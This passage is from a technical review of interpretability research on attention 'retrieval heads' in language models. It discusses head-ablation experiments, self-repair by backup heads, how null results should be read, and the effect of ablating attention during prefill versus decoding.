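where αⱼ is the attention weight, vⱼ the value, W the head's part of the output matrix, and u the direction in the residual stream that raises the answer's logit. A head that attends strongly to the needle but writes something unrelated to the answer gets almost nothing. The method adds up the contributions from the needle's n tokens and subtracts what n average tokens elsewhere in the prompt contribute. In an example with made-up but typical numbers, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token context adds 4.7 to the answer's logit. The other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head's score for that step is about 4.5.

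They tested the method on NoLiMa, a needle benchmark in which the question avoids the needle's wording, so the model has to work out the connection. The copying score hardly registers anything there: the best head's score fell from 0.97 on ordinary needles to 0.03. On 800 trials that they had not used for scoring, the intact Qwen3-8B reached a ROUGE-L score of 0.401. These are the scores after ablating heads chosen in different ways:

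| Heads ablated in Qwen3-8B | Score after 5 heads | Score after 50 heads |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copying score, from ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copying score, from NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero in five of the six models tested and to about 0.1 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B.

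Gema and colleagues repeated the scoring with attention weights alone to see how much of this came from measuring what a head writes. Ablating 50 heads chosen that way left Qwen3-8B with a score of 0.148 and Qwen3-32B with 0.346, while ablating LOCOS heads left Qwen3-32B with 0.077. The two methods did about equally well in two models. The attention-only heads mattered more in Gemma-3-27B, where removing 20 of them lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

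### Heads that change with every token

All these detectors average over many prompts and produce one fixed list of heads per model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying criterion separately at every step of the answer. Their needle was "The magic word is" followed by a random string, which no model could have seen in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads met the criterion at each step, and the set of heads changed a lot from one token to the next. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 238 met the criterion at least once.

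They then ran each step twice. The first time, they noted which heads were copying and discarded the token. The second time, they masked those heads and let the model generate the token again. This lowered accuracy more than masking the same average number of heads from a fixed list. In a 5,000-token haystack, with 20 runs at each setting, accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time they masked up to 20 active heads per step. Other heads started copying in their place, but not well enough to produce the correct answer. One wrong character in the string counts as a complete failure.

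The active heads change from token to token, but Lin and colleagues' figures show that nearly all of them come from a stable pool, which in Llama 3.1 8B is about a tenth of the model's heads. Lin and colleagues instead conclude that the active heads are largely missing even from longer fixed lists. They measure overlap by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. For Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap drops from 0.35 with the fixed top 20 to 0.12 with the top 100, which they read as worse coverage. But with 13 active heads and a list of 100, the average overlap cannot exceed 0.13 even if the list contains every active head. The exact value, 0.1236, implies that the top 100 contained at least 12.4 of the 13 on average. By the same calculation, the top 20 contained at least seven of the 13, and in each of the other four models the top 100 contained about nine tenths or more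 of the active heads. The change from token to token also suggests why masking a fixed list did less damage, because some heads on the list were not copying at any given step.

### The evidence that these heads matter

The studies make a good case that some heads are needed for retrieval. Masking random heads rarely has a comparable effect, and models without their retrieval heads can still do other tasks. Gema and colleagues tested their models on which country a city belongs to, a hundred questions about well-known people and subjects, and sums such as 47 + 23. Scores on these stayed near normal, while scores on NoLiMa collapsed. Wu and colleagues found something similar when Mistral 7B Instruct took the knowledge test MMLU without writing out its reasoning. It scored 57.0% intact, 54.0% with 100 retrieval heads masked and 54.2% with 100 random heads masked.

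The sums also show that the LOCOS heads are not necessary for all reading, because a model has to read both numbers from the prompt to add 47 and 23. But judging by the examples, these questions are very short, and uniform attention over 20 tokens is a much milder disturbance than over 5,000. A stronger control would place the same questions after a long haystack, to test whether the ablated model can still cope with a long prompt at all.

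Ablating retrieval heads also lowers accuracy on tasks that weren't used to choose the heads. In Qwen3-8B, ablating 50 LOCOS heads cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which includes questions about where an object ended up after a series of moves. Across six models and both benchmarks, ablating random heads changed accuracy by at most 0.05 in 11 of the 12 cases. Ablating the LOCOS heads lowered accuracy the most in six of the 12. On MuSiQue, ablating the copying heads lowered accuracy more than ablating the LOCOS heads in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

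*Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (2026) also reports broad transfer. The study used eight tasks that required extracting facts from companies' annual reports. It chose heads on one task with a question-based score, ablated them, and measured accuracy on all eight. The ablations harmed other tasks within each of three models. But the damage from ablating a task's heads in one model poorly predicted the damage in another (R² between 0.02 and 0.15), and some of the same tasks collapsed across models. Some of the damage may therefore reflect how fragile a task is.

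Two groups have used retrieval heads to train or redesign models. Ma and Okazaki trained models to prefer their normal answers to those they gave with retrieval heads masked. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the score on a set of long-context tasks with 128,000-token prompts from 46.40 to 48.68, compared with 47.19 when the rejected answers came from masking other heads. For Qwen3-8B at that length, masking random heads worked slightly better than masking retrieval heads, at 45.86 against 45.62. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, rebuilt a small Qwen model so that only the heads they judged critical to retrieval kept full attention, and the rest used a recurrent form that needs less computation. With seven recurrent heads for each full-attention head, it matched the long-context performance of a design that mixes whole layers at a ratio of three recurrent to one full-attention.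 They retrained the model after the change, so the result is better evidence that their selection of heads is useful than that the original model worked the same way.

The evidence on reasoning is weaker than it first appears. Wu and colleagues report that masking retrieval heads lowers Mistral 7B Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K maths problems when it writes out its reasoning, but not when it answers directly. Before masking, the model got only 2.5% right when answering directly, so its accuracy could hardly fall. With written reasoning, masking 100 retrieval heads cut accuracy from 45.1% to 2.0%, but masking 100 random heads also cut it to 21.3%.

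### Choosing and testing heads on similar prompts

If you pick the 20 highest-scoring heads out of a thousand, a few will have scored well by chance on the prompts used for scoring. Removing the 20 will then seem to have a larger effect on those prompts than on new ones. The studies differ a lot in how well they guard against this. Lin and colleagues chose and masked heads on the same prompt at the same step, so their result shows which heads the model needed for that token, but can't by itself predict which it will need for another prompt. Gema and colleagues chose and tested heads on separate trials from one benchmark, and Wu and colleagues tested theirs on new needles in the same kind of test. Zhang and colleagues chose heads using questions about conversations and tested them on needles, so their result is the hardest to explain by similarity between the two sets of prompts.

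Random heads are also a weak baseline. Roughly half or more of all heads never copy anything in needle tests, so a random set is mostly heads that do little in those tests. Removing almost any set of more active heads might hurt performance more. It would be fairer to compare retrieval heads with heads from the same layers that matter just as much for ordinary text.

A further worry about LOCOS is that it picks heads because they raise the answer's logit, so removing them is almost guaranteed to lower that logit. To address this, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores. In their view, these heads also contribute strongly to the answer, but from outside the needle. Removing them had little effect, and the researchers take this as ruling out the objection.

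I would expect a negative score to arise differently.

A head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit from the needle's positions, and removing such a head should do no harm. The correction for length makes this the likelier source of a strongly negative score. Even if the 12-token needle in the example added nothing, contributions from outside it would have to raise the answer's logit by 249 in total to bring the score down to −1. The transfer to MuSiQue and BABILong is therefore better evidence against the objection than this control.

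### Reading a fact and storing it

A head can be necessary for retrieving needles without storing the facts in them. A head's weights are the same for every prompt, and the strongest heads in Llama 2 7B 80K copied from every needle in the tests, so the weights cannot contain the needle about the sandwich in Dolores Park. That content has to come from states that the model computes from the prompt, such as the cached values at the needle's tokens. Masking the head only during decoding leaves those values in the cache but stops the head from reading them.

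The incomplete answers don't show whether masking heads removed part of the needle from memory or only stopped the model from copying it. Wu and colleagues write that "each retrieval head holds a small piece" of the needle, which would explain an answer that leaves out the sandwich. But the same answer would result if the masked heads were the ones that copied "eat a sandwich" and the remaining heads copied the rest. In that case, the missing phrase could still be intact in the cache. Wu and colleagues offer their description as an intuition, and elsewhere they describe attention layers as carrying out algorithms, which fits the copying explanation better.

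Three different mechanisms would produce the ablation results described so far. In one, the fact stays in the needle's own cache entries and the head reads it there. In another, earlier layers have already copied the fact to the question's tokens, and the head reads it from those. In the third, the head moves only the words "San Francisco" from the question to the final position, where a later head uses them to find the needle. In each case, removing the head ruins retrieval, removing random heads does not, and the model can still say which country Paris is in.

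The scores used to choose the heads distinguish these possibilities better than the ablations do. A high copying score means that, in the intact model, the head attends mostly to the needle token about to appear in the answer. A high LOCOS score means that the information the head reads from the needle's positions raises the answer's logit. Together with the ablations, these scores are fairly good evidence that the model reads from the needle's own entries in those layers, though they don't rule out further copies elsewhere. Question-based scores are less specific, because a head that attends to the needle from the question's tokens may be moving the fact to those tokens or only helping to locate it. Zhang and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their heads work.

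The selected heads' layers also don't show where retrieval takes place. In the Qwen3 models, the best LOCOS heads are all in the last quarter of the layers, but the score favours late heads because their output reaches the logits most directly. Gema and colleagues compared the score with patching, which copies one head's output from a normal run into a run without a usable needle and measures how far the answer recovers. Both methods favoured late layers, but only two of the top ten heads matched in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They warn that a claim about "where retrieval lives" based only on the LOCOS heads' layers "would not survive a different detector".

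Even the position that a head reads from can be misleading. In Gema and colleagues' running example, the prompt connects a person named Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" while raising the logit of "Yuki". They attribute this conversion to the head's output matrices. Those matrices are fixed, so they could turn "Paris" into "France", a connection that is the same in every prompt, but they could not produce "Yuki" from "Eiffel Tower" alone, because only this prompt links the two. If a real head behaves this way, the name must have reached the "Eiffel Tower" tokens before the head reads them.

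## If removing a head changes nothing, was the head unused?

A head may have been used even if removing it changes nothing, because another head may be able to do the same job. Suppose two heads, A and B, can each copy "Dolores" from the needle to the final position, and each head that does so raises the logit of "Dolores" by 4. With neither head, the best wrong token leads "Dolores" by 3. The table gives the lead of "Dolores" in two cases, one where both heads always copy and one where B copies only when A has not.

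| Heads removed | Lead if both always copy | Lead if B only stands in for A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | Right |
| A | 1 | 1 | Right |
| B | 1 | 1 | Right |
| A and B | −3 | −3 | Wrong |

In both arrangements, removing either head alone leaves accuracy at 100%, while removing both reduces it to zero. Someone who measured only the single ablations and added their effects would predict that removing both heads does nothing.

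If heads A and B both always copy, removing either one lowers the logit by 4, although accuracy doesn't change. Removing both lowers the logit by 8, the sum of the two separate losses. If B copies only when A is removed, removing either head alone changes neither accuracy nor the logit.

### Direct and total effects

A head's direct effect is how much its output adds to the correct token's logit, ignoring anything later layers do with that output. Its total effect is how far the logit falls when a researcher removes the head and lets the later layers recompute. When head B compensates for removing head A, A has a direct effect of 4 and a total effect of zero. The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. A head that brings "San Francisco" from the question to the final position may add nothing to the logit of "Dolores", but a later head may depend on that information to find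 the needle.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between two changes:

self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Replacing its output with its output on unrelated text removes nearly all of that, so the direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the measured drop is less than half of the head's direct effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which gave self-repair its best-known name, reports that the two measures of importance, direct effect and the effect of ablation, were much less correlated than one would expect.

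### The first backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) discovered self-repair in GPT-2 small, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied the kind of sentence that Li and Janson later used, in which Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model should name "Mary" as the recipient. They found three heads that attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy the name, and called them name movers. They removed heads by mean ablation, averaging over similar sentences with three unrelated names. Removing all three name movers together lowered the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 5%.

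They then looked for heads whose direct effect grew after the removal, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Only four of these behaved much like the name movers. Two others copied both names equally, and the remaining two mostly copied the wrong name. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup behavior came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Rushing and Nanda later pointed out that on more varied text the backup heads sometimes move names even when nothing has been removed, so they don't serve only as backups.

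### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair happens outside this type of sentence. They replaced the outputs of single heads in several families of models, using a million tokens of ordinary training text for Pythia-1B. In every family, self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers. It was usually incomplete, so the logit still fell a little. The amount varied greatly from token to token, even for a single head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

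They identified two mechanisms. One is the final normalisation layer, which divides the last residual vector by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so S drops to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains is scaled up. If nothing else changes after the head,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

If the right token's logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, losing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% rescaling would therefore be enough to produce all the self-repair in the earlier example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling contributes around 30% on average, though they sometimes describe this as a share of the head's direct effect and sometimes as a share of the self-repair.

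In the other mechanism, MLP neurons partly cancel what earlier components have written. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

Neither mechanism gives the model a second way to read the prompt. Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, apart from any fixed biases, so it cannot return "Dolores" to first place once another token has overtaken it. The neurons stop subtracting from the logit for "Dolores" but add nothing to it. Self-repair in the logits is therefore poor evidence that the model has another copy of the needle, or another head that can find it.

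Copying from the prompt may be less prone to self-repair. Rushing and Nanda mention anecdotally that induction heads do not seem to be repaired. These heads continue a repeated pattern by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next, which is close to what retrieval heads do.

A more recent study argues that no component switches on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four chat models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting that signal, they adjusted it by degrees, from its normal value (λ = 1) to its value for the opposite statement (λ = −1). They then measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

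contribution = own + γλ

Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and the lines predicted intermediate doses fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91). For 52 of the 68, the slope was negative, meaning the contribution grew steadily as the signal weakened. If a component responded only after the signal had gone, its contribution would stay level and then jump. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes. If backup heads generally work like this, they should already respond when the main heads are weakened by a quarter or a half.

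### Looking for backups after removing the main heads

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn the problem into a search method, which they call CoAx. The researcher supplies a set S of main heads. For each other head u, the method measures the effect of removing u twice, once with S in place and once with S already removed. With z for the model's logits and a subscript for the heads removed,

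δ(u) = z − z₍ᵤ₎

δ(u | S) = z₍S₎ − z₍S and u₎

score(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)]

Here E measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. In the opening example, with S containing only A, head B gets a high score because removing it changes the logits only once A is gone, while an irrelevant head scores zero. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfect backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model, so no score based on those alone can distinguish them.

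They tested CoAx on the name task, using the three name movers as S and checking whether it could find the eight documented backups among the 141 remaining heads. CoAx ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But its top eight heads included only four of the eight backups. When they used 16 other sets of three heads as S, matched to the name movers for damage and depth, the 94% fell to about 40%, so the method needs the right main heads to start from.

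The same experiments show how badly single effects can add up. The intact model's lead for the right name was 2.57, and these are the reductions:

| Heads set to zero | Sum of the single effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Even with all eleven heads removed, the model kept about half of its lead and answered correctly 71% of the time, so other components must also contribute.

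The backups were also already active in the intact model, where they contributed 0.57 to the lead. Their contribution rose to 1.68 when the name movers were removed. As Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' output rose almost linearly, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict, reaching 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0% above normal.

No backup heads are documented outside the name task, so Gong and colleagues measured repair by removing the main heads and then freezing one other head at the output it had in the intact model. They counted any further loss as repair that this head had been doing. They ran 12 tests, one for each combination of three prompt templates and four sets of main heads. CoAx scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of the 12, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so the score only weakly predicts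 which heads do the repair.

In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads along with ten heads that CoAx had chosen. In all eight, this did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads. In three of them, though, removing the next ten induction heads instead did even more damage. CoAx clearly succeeded on one well-studied circuit, but its results elsewhere were more modest, and they did not try it on needle tests.

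### When the prompt itself is redundant

A model can also predict correctly without part of its prompt. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLPs to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only clean sequences. At test time they replaced between 10% and 90% of the numbers with zeros or other wrong values, but never the last one. With a tenth of the numbers set to zero, the larger model still predicted the next number correctly 94.9% of the time. Garg and Beck also tested five chat models on questions with deleted, replaced or misspelled words, or with irrelevant sentences inserted.

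To trace the recovery, they ran the damaged prompt and patched in states from the clean one. In the first layer of their ten-layer model, patching a damaged position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as patching an undamaged one. A few layers later, the undamaged positions mattered more, and in the last layers nearly all the effect came from patching the final position. The chat models showed a similar shift. Patching locates where the difference between the two prompts still matters, but it doesn't show that the model reconstructed the missing numbers, since one can work out that 12 comes next in 2, 4, 0, 8, 10 without restoring the 6.

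Garg and Beck then forced uniform attention in four, six or all eight heads of one layer at a time and averaged the results over the ten layers. With all eight heads changed, accuracy hardly moved:

| Numbers set to zero | Accuracy with normal attention | Accuracy with uniform attention in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 22.5% |

This cannot mean that attention was unused, because in a model without MLPs, attention is still the only way for information about the earlier numbers to reach the final position. The ablations always left the 72 heads in the other nine layers intact, and those heads were apparently enough.

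At 10% damage, no single layer can have been indispensable, because one layer at zero would have limited the average across layers to 90% even if the other nine were perfect. The average could still have hidden a moderate loss in one layer. Garg and Beck conclude that repair draws on the accumulated residual stream and not on any single specialised head. That is reasonable as long as the residual stream isn't taken as an alternative to attention, since the heads put the information there.

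### Null results in retrieval tests

Repetition in a prompt can also make a retrieval ablation look harmless. If a contract names the buyer on every page, blocking attention to one mention may change nothing, because the heads can attend to another. Needle tests usually avoid this by stating the fact only once. Using a random code as the needle also keeps the model from guessing the answer.

Removing a single head sometimes affects accuracy. *SEAL* (2025) describes removing heads one at a time from LongChat-7B as it retrieved numbers of up to five digits from a long text. Removing some heads changed accuracy by about 20% or more, in either direction. Some null results probably occur because other heads can do the same job. When Lin and colleagues masked the heads that were copying at each step, other heads began to copy in their place, but not well enough for the model to answer correctly.

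When heads have overlapping functions, an ablation can easily be too small to show an effect. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, used random five-character codes as needles. Masking all 87 retrieval heads detected in OLMo-2-7B cut accuracy from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. Bayram also zeroed some of the dimensions that retrieval heads use to track position. Doing this to the same number of heads in every model produced false nulls, because models with more retrieval heads had more left intact.

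Even a complete list of the heads one detector finds may miss the backups, because different detectors produce different lists. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 22% of the heads found by either of Bayram's two detectors were found by both. If the two lists are equally long, removing every head on one leaves about 64% of the other intact.

A null result can also come from the scoring. If the intact model favors the correct answer by a wide margin, ablation can remove much of that margin without changing accuracy. Ablation can also have little visible effect when the intact model already scores poorly. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026), a study of retrieval from sets of images, found smaller ablation effects with larger sets. The questions had yes-or-no answers, and on the larger sets the intact models were already close to guessing, so their scores had little room to fall.

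Removing more heads at once helps when several heads do the same job, but removing too many damages the model's performance in general. In Wu and colleagues' study, masking 100 random heads more than halved Mistral 7B Instruct's accuracy on maths problems. A researcher who tries only ten heads and then a hundred may see no effect followed by general breakdown, and miss the range in which retrieval fails before other abilities do. Large ablations also leave fewer heads for comparison. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), which examines how models count items in long texts, compares selected heads with random heads from the same layers. In its largest ablation on one task, one layer had too few unselected heads left, so the control included two of the selected ones.

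### What a null result can support

If removing a head doesn't change the score, the ablation may not have worked. For instance, it may have begun after the model had already computed a one-token answer. A null result therefore needs a positive control, in which the same code, applied at the same stage to the same prompts, lowers the score when it ablates heads that the model certainly needs.

Showing that a head was unused also requires joint ablations, which remove the head together with others that might cover for it. Nobody can test every combination, since a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs alone. Researchers therefore have to choose which heads to remove together, for instance by retrieval score or with CoAx. Wang and colleagues showed that this choice can mislead. To check whether their account of the name task was complete, they removed the same heads from their 26-head circuit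 and from the full model, then compared the results. The results were close when they removed random sets or all the heads of one type. But when they searched for sets that produced a large gap, they found some for which it reached 87% of the intact model's lead.

Suppose a researcher zeroes 20 heads while the model retrieves random codes from 100 prompts. Every answer is still right, and the log-probability of the correct code barely changes. Zeroing ten known retrieval heads with the same script hurts retrieval without destroying it, and zeroing the 20 heads as well does not hurt it further. The researcher can conclude that the model rarely or never needs the 20 heads for prompts like these, and that they do not compensate for the loss of the ten. The test can't rule out occasional failures, since none in 100 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

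The 20 heads may copy from the needle in the intact model, with another component compensating when they are removed, so the result does not show that they are inactive. In a hybrid model, that component could be a recurrent layer, which a search limited to attention heads would miss. The heads' attention weights and direct effects would show whether they copy. The result also does not show whether the states these heads attend to contain the fact, because removing the heads leaves those states unchanged.

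Backup heads can, however, provide evidence that is otherwise hard to get. If removing the main heads leads another head to start copying from the needle's cache entries, and the answer then depends on that head, the fact must already have been accessible to it in the intact model, even though the model was not using that head to retrieve the fact.

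## Does it matter whether attention is changed while the prompt is read or while the answer is written?

The stage matters because an ablation during prefill can change both what the model writes into its cache and what the question's tokens and the last prompt token read from it. If retrieval then fails, the fact may be missing from the cache, or it may be there but not be read. An ablation during decoding leaves the prompt's cached entries unchanged and affects only how the answer's tokens use them.

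If a researcher switches off one head in layer 10 of a 32-layer transformer during prefill, the keys and values in layers 1 to 10 stay the same, since the model computes them before the head acts. From layer 11 upward, the keys and values of every prompt token can change, including the needle's. Switching the head back on for decoding does not undo those changes.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PDTrim*, derive an upper limit on the error this causes in an attention layer's output while the model writes. Their method removes whole layers to save computation, but the argument applies to any change in the model:

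‖error‖ ≤ (L/√d) (‖Δq‖ ‖K‖ + ‖q‖ ‖ΔK‖) ‖V‖ + ‖ΔV‖

Here q is the newest token's query, K and V are all the keys and values it can read, Δ marks a change in one of these, and L is a constant that measures how sharply the softmax responds. If the change happens only during decoding, ΔK and ΔV are zero for every prompt token. A change during prefill can make them nonzero for every prompt token, and the model then reads the faulty entries at every step of the answer. The actual damage could be small even if the upper limit is large, but they also report that removing layers during prefill usually lowers performance more than removing them during decoding.

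### Twenty combinations in one hybrid model

Michalak and Abreu varied the two stages separately in RecurrentGemma-2B, the hybrid model with eight windowed attention layers. They used the San Francisco needle and the hundred prompts described earlier, and changed the weights of all ten heads in every attention layer. In each stage they applied one of these settings:

- Keep leaves attention alone.
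- Omit zeroes the weights on the needle's tokens.
- Only zeroes the weights on everything except the needle.
- Binary does the same as Only, but also gives every needle token the same weight, namely the average over the needle.
- Null zeroes all the weights.

They left out Null during decoding because it amounts to removing every head, and the model scores zero without them. That leaves twenty combinations. The scores are percentages of the maximum of five points per prompt:

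| Decoding setting | Prefill: Keep | Prefill: Omit | Prefill: Only | Prefill: Binary | Prefill: Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 50.3 | 63.0 | 70.6 | 0.0 | 68.8 |
| Omit | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Only | 85.7 | 53.0 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| Binary | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The effect of removing all attention during prefill depends on what the model can attend to during decoding. With normal decoding, removing prefill attention raises the score from 50.3% to 68.8%. When decoding can attend only to the needle, removing it cuts the score from 85.7% to 17.0%. The average of these two effects is a loss of about 25 points, which describes neither case. A researcher with only the normal-decoding result would have concluded that attention during prefill is slightly harmful, when the other result suggests that it is essential.

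Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval needs attention to the needle during decoding, plus enough context in at least one of the two stages. This fits the grid well. With normal decoding, the answer's tokens can attend to the question, the cue and the answer so far, so they can get context directly. When attention during decoding is limited to the needle, the context has to come from prefill. It seems to come mostly from tokens other than the needle, because the score is 53.0% when prefill attention covers everything except the needle, but 18.2% when it covers only the needle. "Context" here could mean the question, the words around the needle, or the attention sink, and the grid does not separate them.

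The model gets the highest score in the grid, 85.7%, when it can attend only to the needle during decoding. The researcher has already found the needle in that case, so the score measures copying more than searching. The unmodified model, which has to search, gets 50.3%. Michalak and Abreu note that many of the manipulations improve on this baseline, but they do not explain why removing attention during prefill should help.

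The last column contains the best evidence about where the needle's content was. With no attention during prefill, no attention head can have passed that content to later tokens. The model still scores 68.8% if it can attend to the needle during decoding, and 0.0% if it cannot. So the needle's own cache entries contained enough to answer from, and the model used them, even though only the recurrent layers had mixed in information from other tokens. This result is for a model without prefill attention, and the intact model may also draw on other copies. The experiment has no control that omits an equally long stretch of the haystack during decoding, but copying is normal under Only, so Omit is unlikely to fail just because some attention is missing.

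### Why the Binary results say little

Michalak and Abreu meant the Binary setting to test whether the model needs particular attention weights or only some access to the needle's tokens. They conclude from the low scores in this setting that the exact weights matter. But to copy a sentence, a head has to pick out the next token, and in the intact model they saw a large peak on that token. Binary flattens the peak, so at each step the head outputs an average of the whole needle, weighting "sandwich", "Dolores" and "sunny" equally. Any model that copies token by token would fail this test, even if it were insensitive to small differences in the weights. Michalak and Abreu acknowledge that the peak probably moves along the needle as the model writes, which would make the method inadequate.

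With Binary during prefill, the model writes mostly nonsense. This is hard to explain from the description alone, because Binary puts the same total weight on the needle as Only does and just spreads it evenly, yet the score with normal decoding falls from 70.6% to 0.0%. An implementation detail may be responsible. With Binary during decoding alone, the model writes fluent answers unrelated to the question, such as "The most important thing is to be kind."

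### Needles outside the window

With normal prefill and the needle omitted during decoding, the score in the grid is 3.7% instead of zero, so the cache seems able to hold information about a needle the model no longer sees. Michalak and Abreu propose that the cache preserves "implicit retrieval information" about needles that have left the 2,048-token attention window.

The evidence for this is thin. A score of 3.7% is 18.5 points out of 500, all from one needle and one question. A model could also guess some of the phrases that earn partial credit, such as "sunny day" and "Dolores Park", from general knowledge of San Francisco.

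The published accounts of where these points fell also conflict. Michalak and Abreu write that the successes occur only when the needle is within the window during decoding, which would be odd, since Omit hides exactly those needles. In a bachelor's thesis on the same experiments, *Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers*, Michalak reports that the needle was outside the window in every successful case. The successes form a triangle in the top right corner of the map of results, where the prompts are longest and the depth is closest to 0%. The triangle begins at a prompt length of 2,387 tokens, the first length tested above 2,048.

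The thesis's account is probably right, and the captions probably have the depth axis reversed. According to the captions, a depth of 0% means the very end of the prompt, which would put the triangle's needles inside the window. But if the successes depended on the needle being inside the window, they should also have appeared in prompts shorter than 2,048 tokens, where every needle is inside it. The triangle makes sense only if 0% means the beginning of the prompt, as is usual in needle tests.

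On this reading, the needle is clearly outside the window in 18 of the 100 prompts and almost at the edge in one more. In those 18 prompts, the model doesn't attend to the needle during decoding anyway, so Omit has nothing to remove. The 3.7% is then the unmodified model's score on needles it can no longer attend to, at about one point out of five per prompt.

The other scores with normal prefill support this. Perfect answers on all 82 remaining prompts would contribute 82.0%, and adding 3.7% gives 85.7%, which is exactly the score when the model attends only to the needle during decoding (Only). Binary during decoding also gives 3.7%, so the prompts with distant needles probably contributed the same 18.5 points under all three settings. If implemented literally, Only and Binary would have zeroed all attention in those prompts, and a model without any attention scores zero, so the code probably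 left attention unchanged when the needle was out of view. If this reconstruction is correct, Omit during decoding reduced the score to zero on every prompt where it removed anything, which is stronger evidence that the model reads directly from the needle than the published score of 3.7%.

There is still something to explain, because the unmodified model did get some points on needles outside its window. These points disappear when the model cannot attend to the needle during prefill, so some trace of the needle must have survived from that stage. The trace could have been in several places:

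- Later prompt tokens may have picked up some of the needle's content during prefill and still been inside the window. This is relay, and it is the only one of these explanations that puts the information in the cache.
- The recurrent layers may have carried it. They process what the attention layers add to the residual stream, so cutting prefill attention to the needle would also remove it from the recurrent state.
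- The first answer token may have helped. The model chooses this token during prefill, and Michalak states that the window did not apply in that stage, so the last prompt token could attend to the needle directly. Starting with "The", as the needle does, could set the model on a path toward the right wording.
- The model may have guessed some of the phrases. Guessing alone is an unlikely explanation, because the model could presumably have guessed just as well without prefill attention to the needle, and it then scored zero. A hint from the first token followed by a guess is harder to exclude.

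The thesis mentions the first answer token as an alternative explanation to the cache, but the workshop paper does not. Supplying the same first answer token in every condition would rule out that explanation, and using a needle that contains a random code would rule out guessing.

### Removing heads in one stage or in both

Michalak and Abreu also removed whole heads, either during decoding only or in both stages. In each attention layer they kept the k heads with the lowest entropy,

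H = −Σₜ aₜ log₂ aₜ

where aₜ is the head's attention weight on token t. A head that concentrates on a few tokens has low entropy. This is a rough way to find retrieval heads, since a head that puts almost all its weight on the attention sink also has low entropy.

In RecurrentGemma-2B the stage made a large difference. When the researchers removed heads only during decoding, the score rose as they removed more, until only one of the ten heads per layer was left. When they removed heads in both stages, the score fell below 20% almost immediately. *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval*, an earlier study of the same model by Zani, Michalak and Abreu, found that two of ten heads were nearly enough for retrieval. That study removed heads only during decoding, so its result shows only how few heads the model needs to read an intact cache.

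Michalak and Abreu attribute the collapse to faulty cache entries that the ablated model writes and then keeps rereading. Their own grid shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. Removing all the heads during prefill should damage the cache at least as much as removing one or two, but with normal decoding it raised the score to 68.8%. Removing a few heads only during decoding was also harmless. Only the combination caused the collapse, so here too the effect of removing heads at one stage depends on what is done at the other.

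The larger models showed smaller differences. RecurrentGemma-9B lost accuracy under both versions, and more when heads were removed in both stages. The two curves were nearly the same for Jamba-Mini-1.6, though it scored about five points higher with heads removed in both stages, until only six of the 32 heads per layer remained. Michalak and Abreu suggest that ablation during prefill matters less as models grow.

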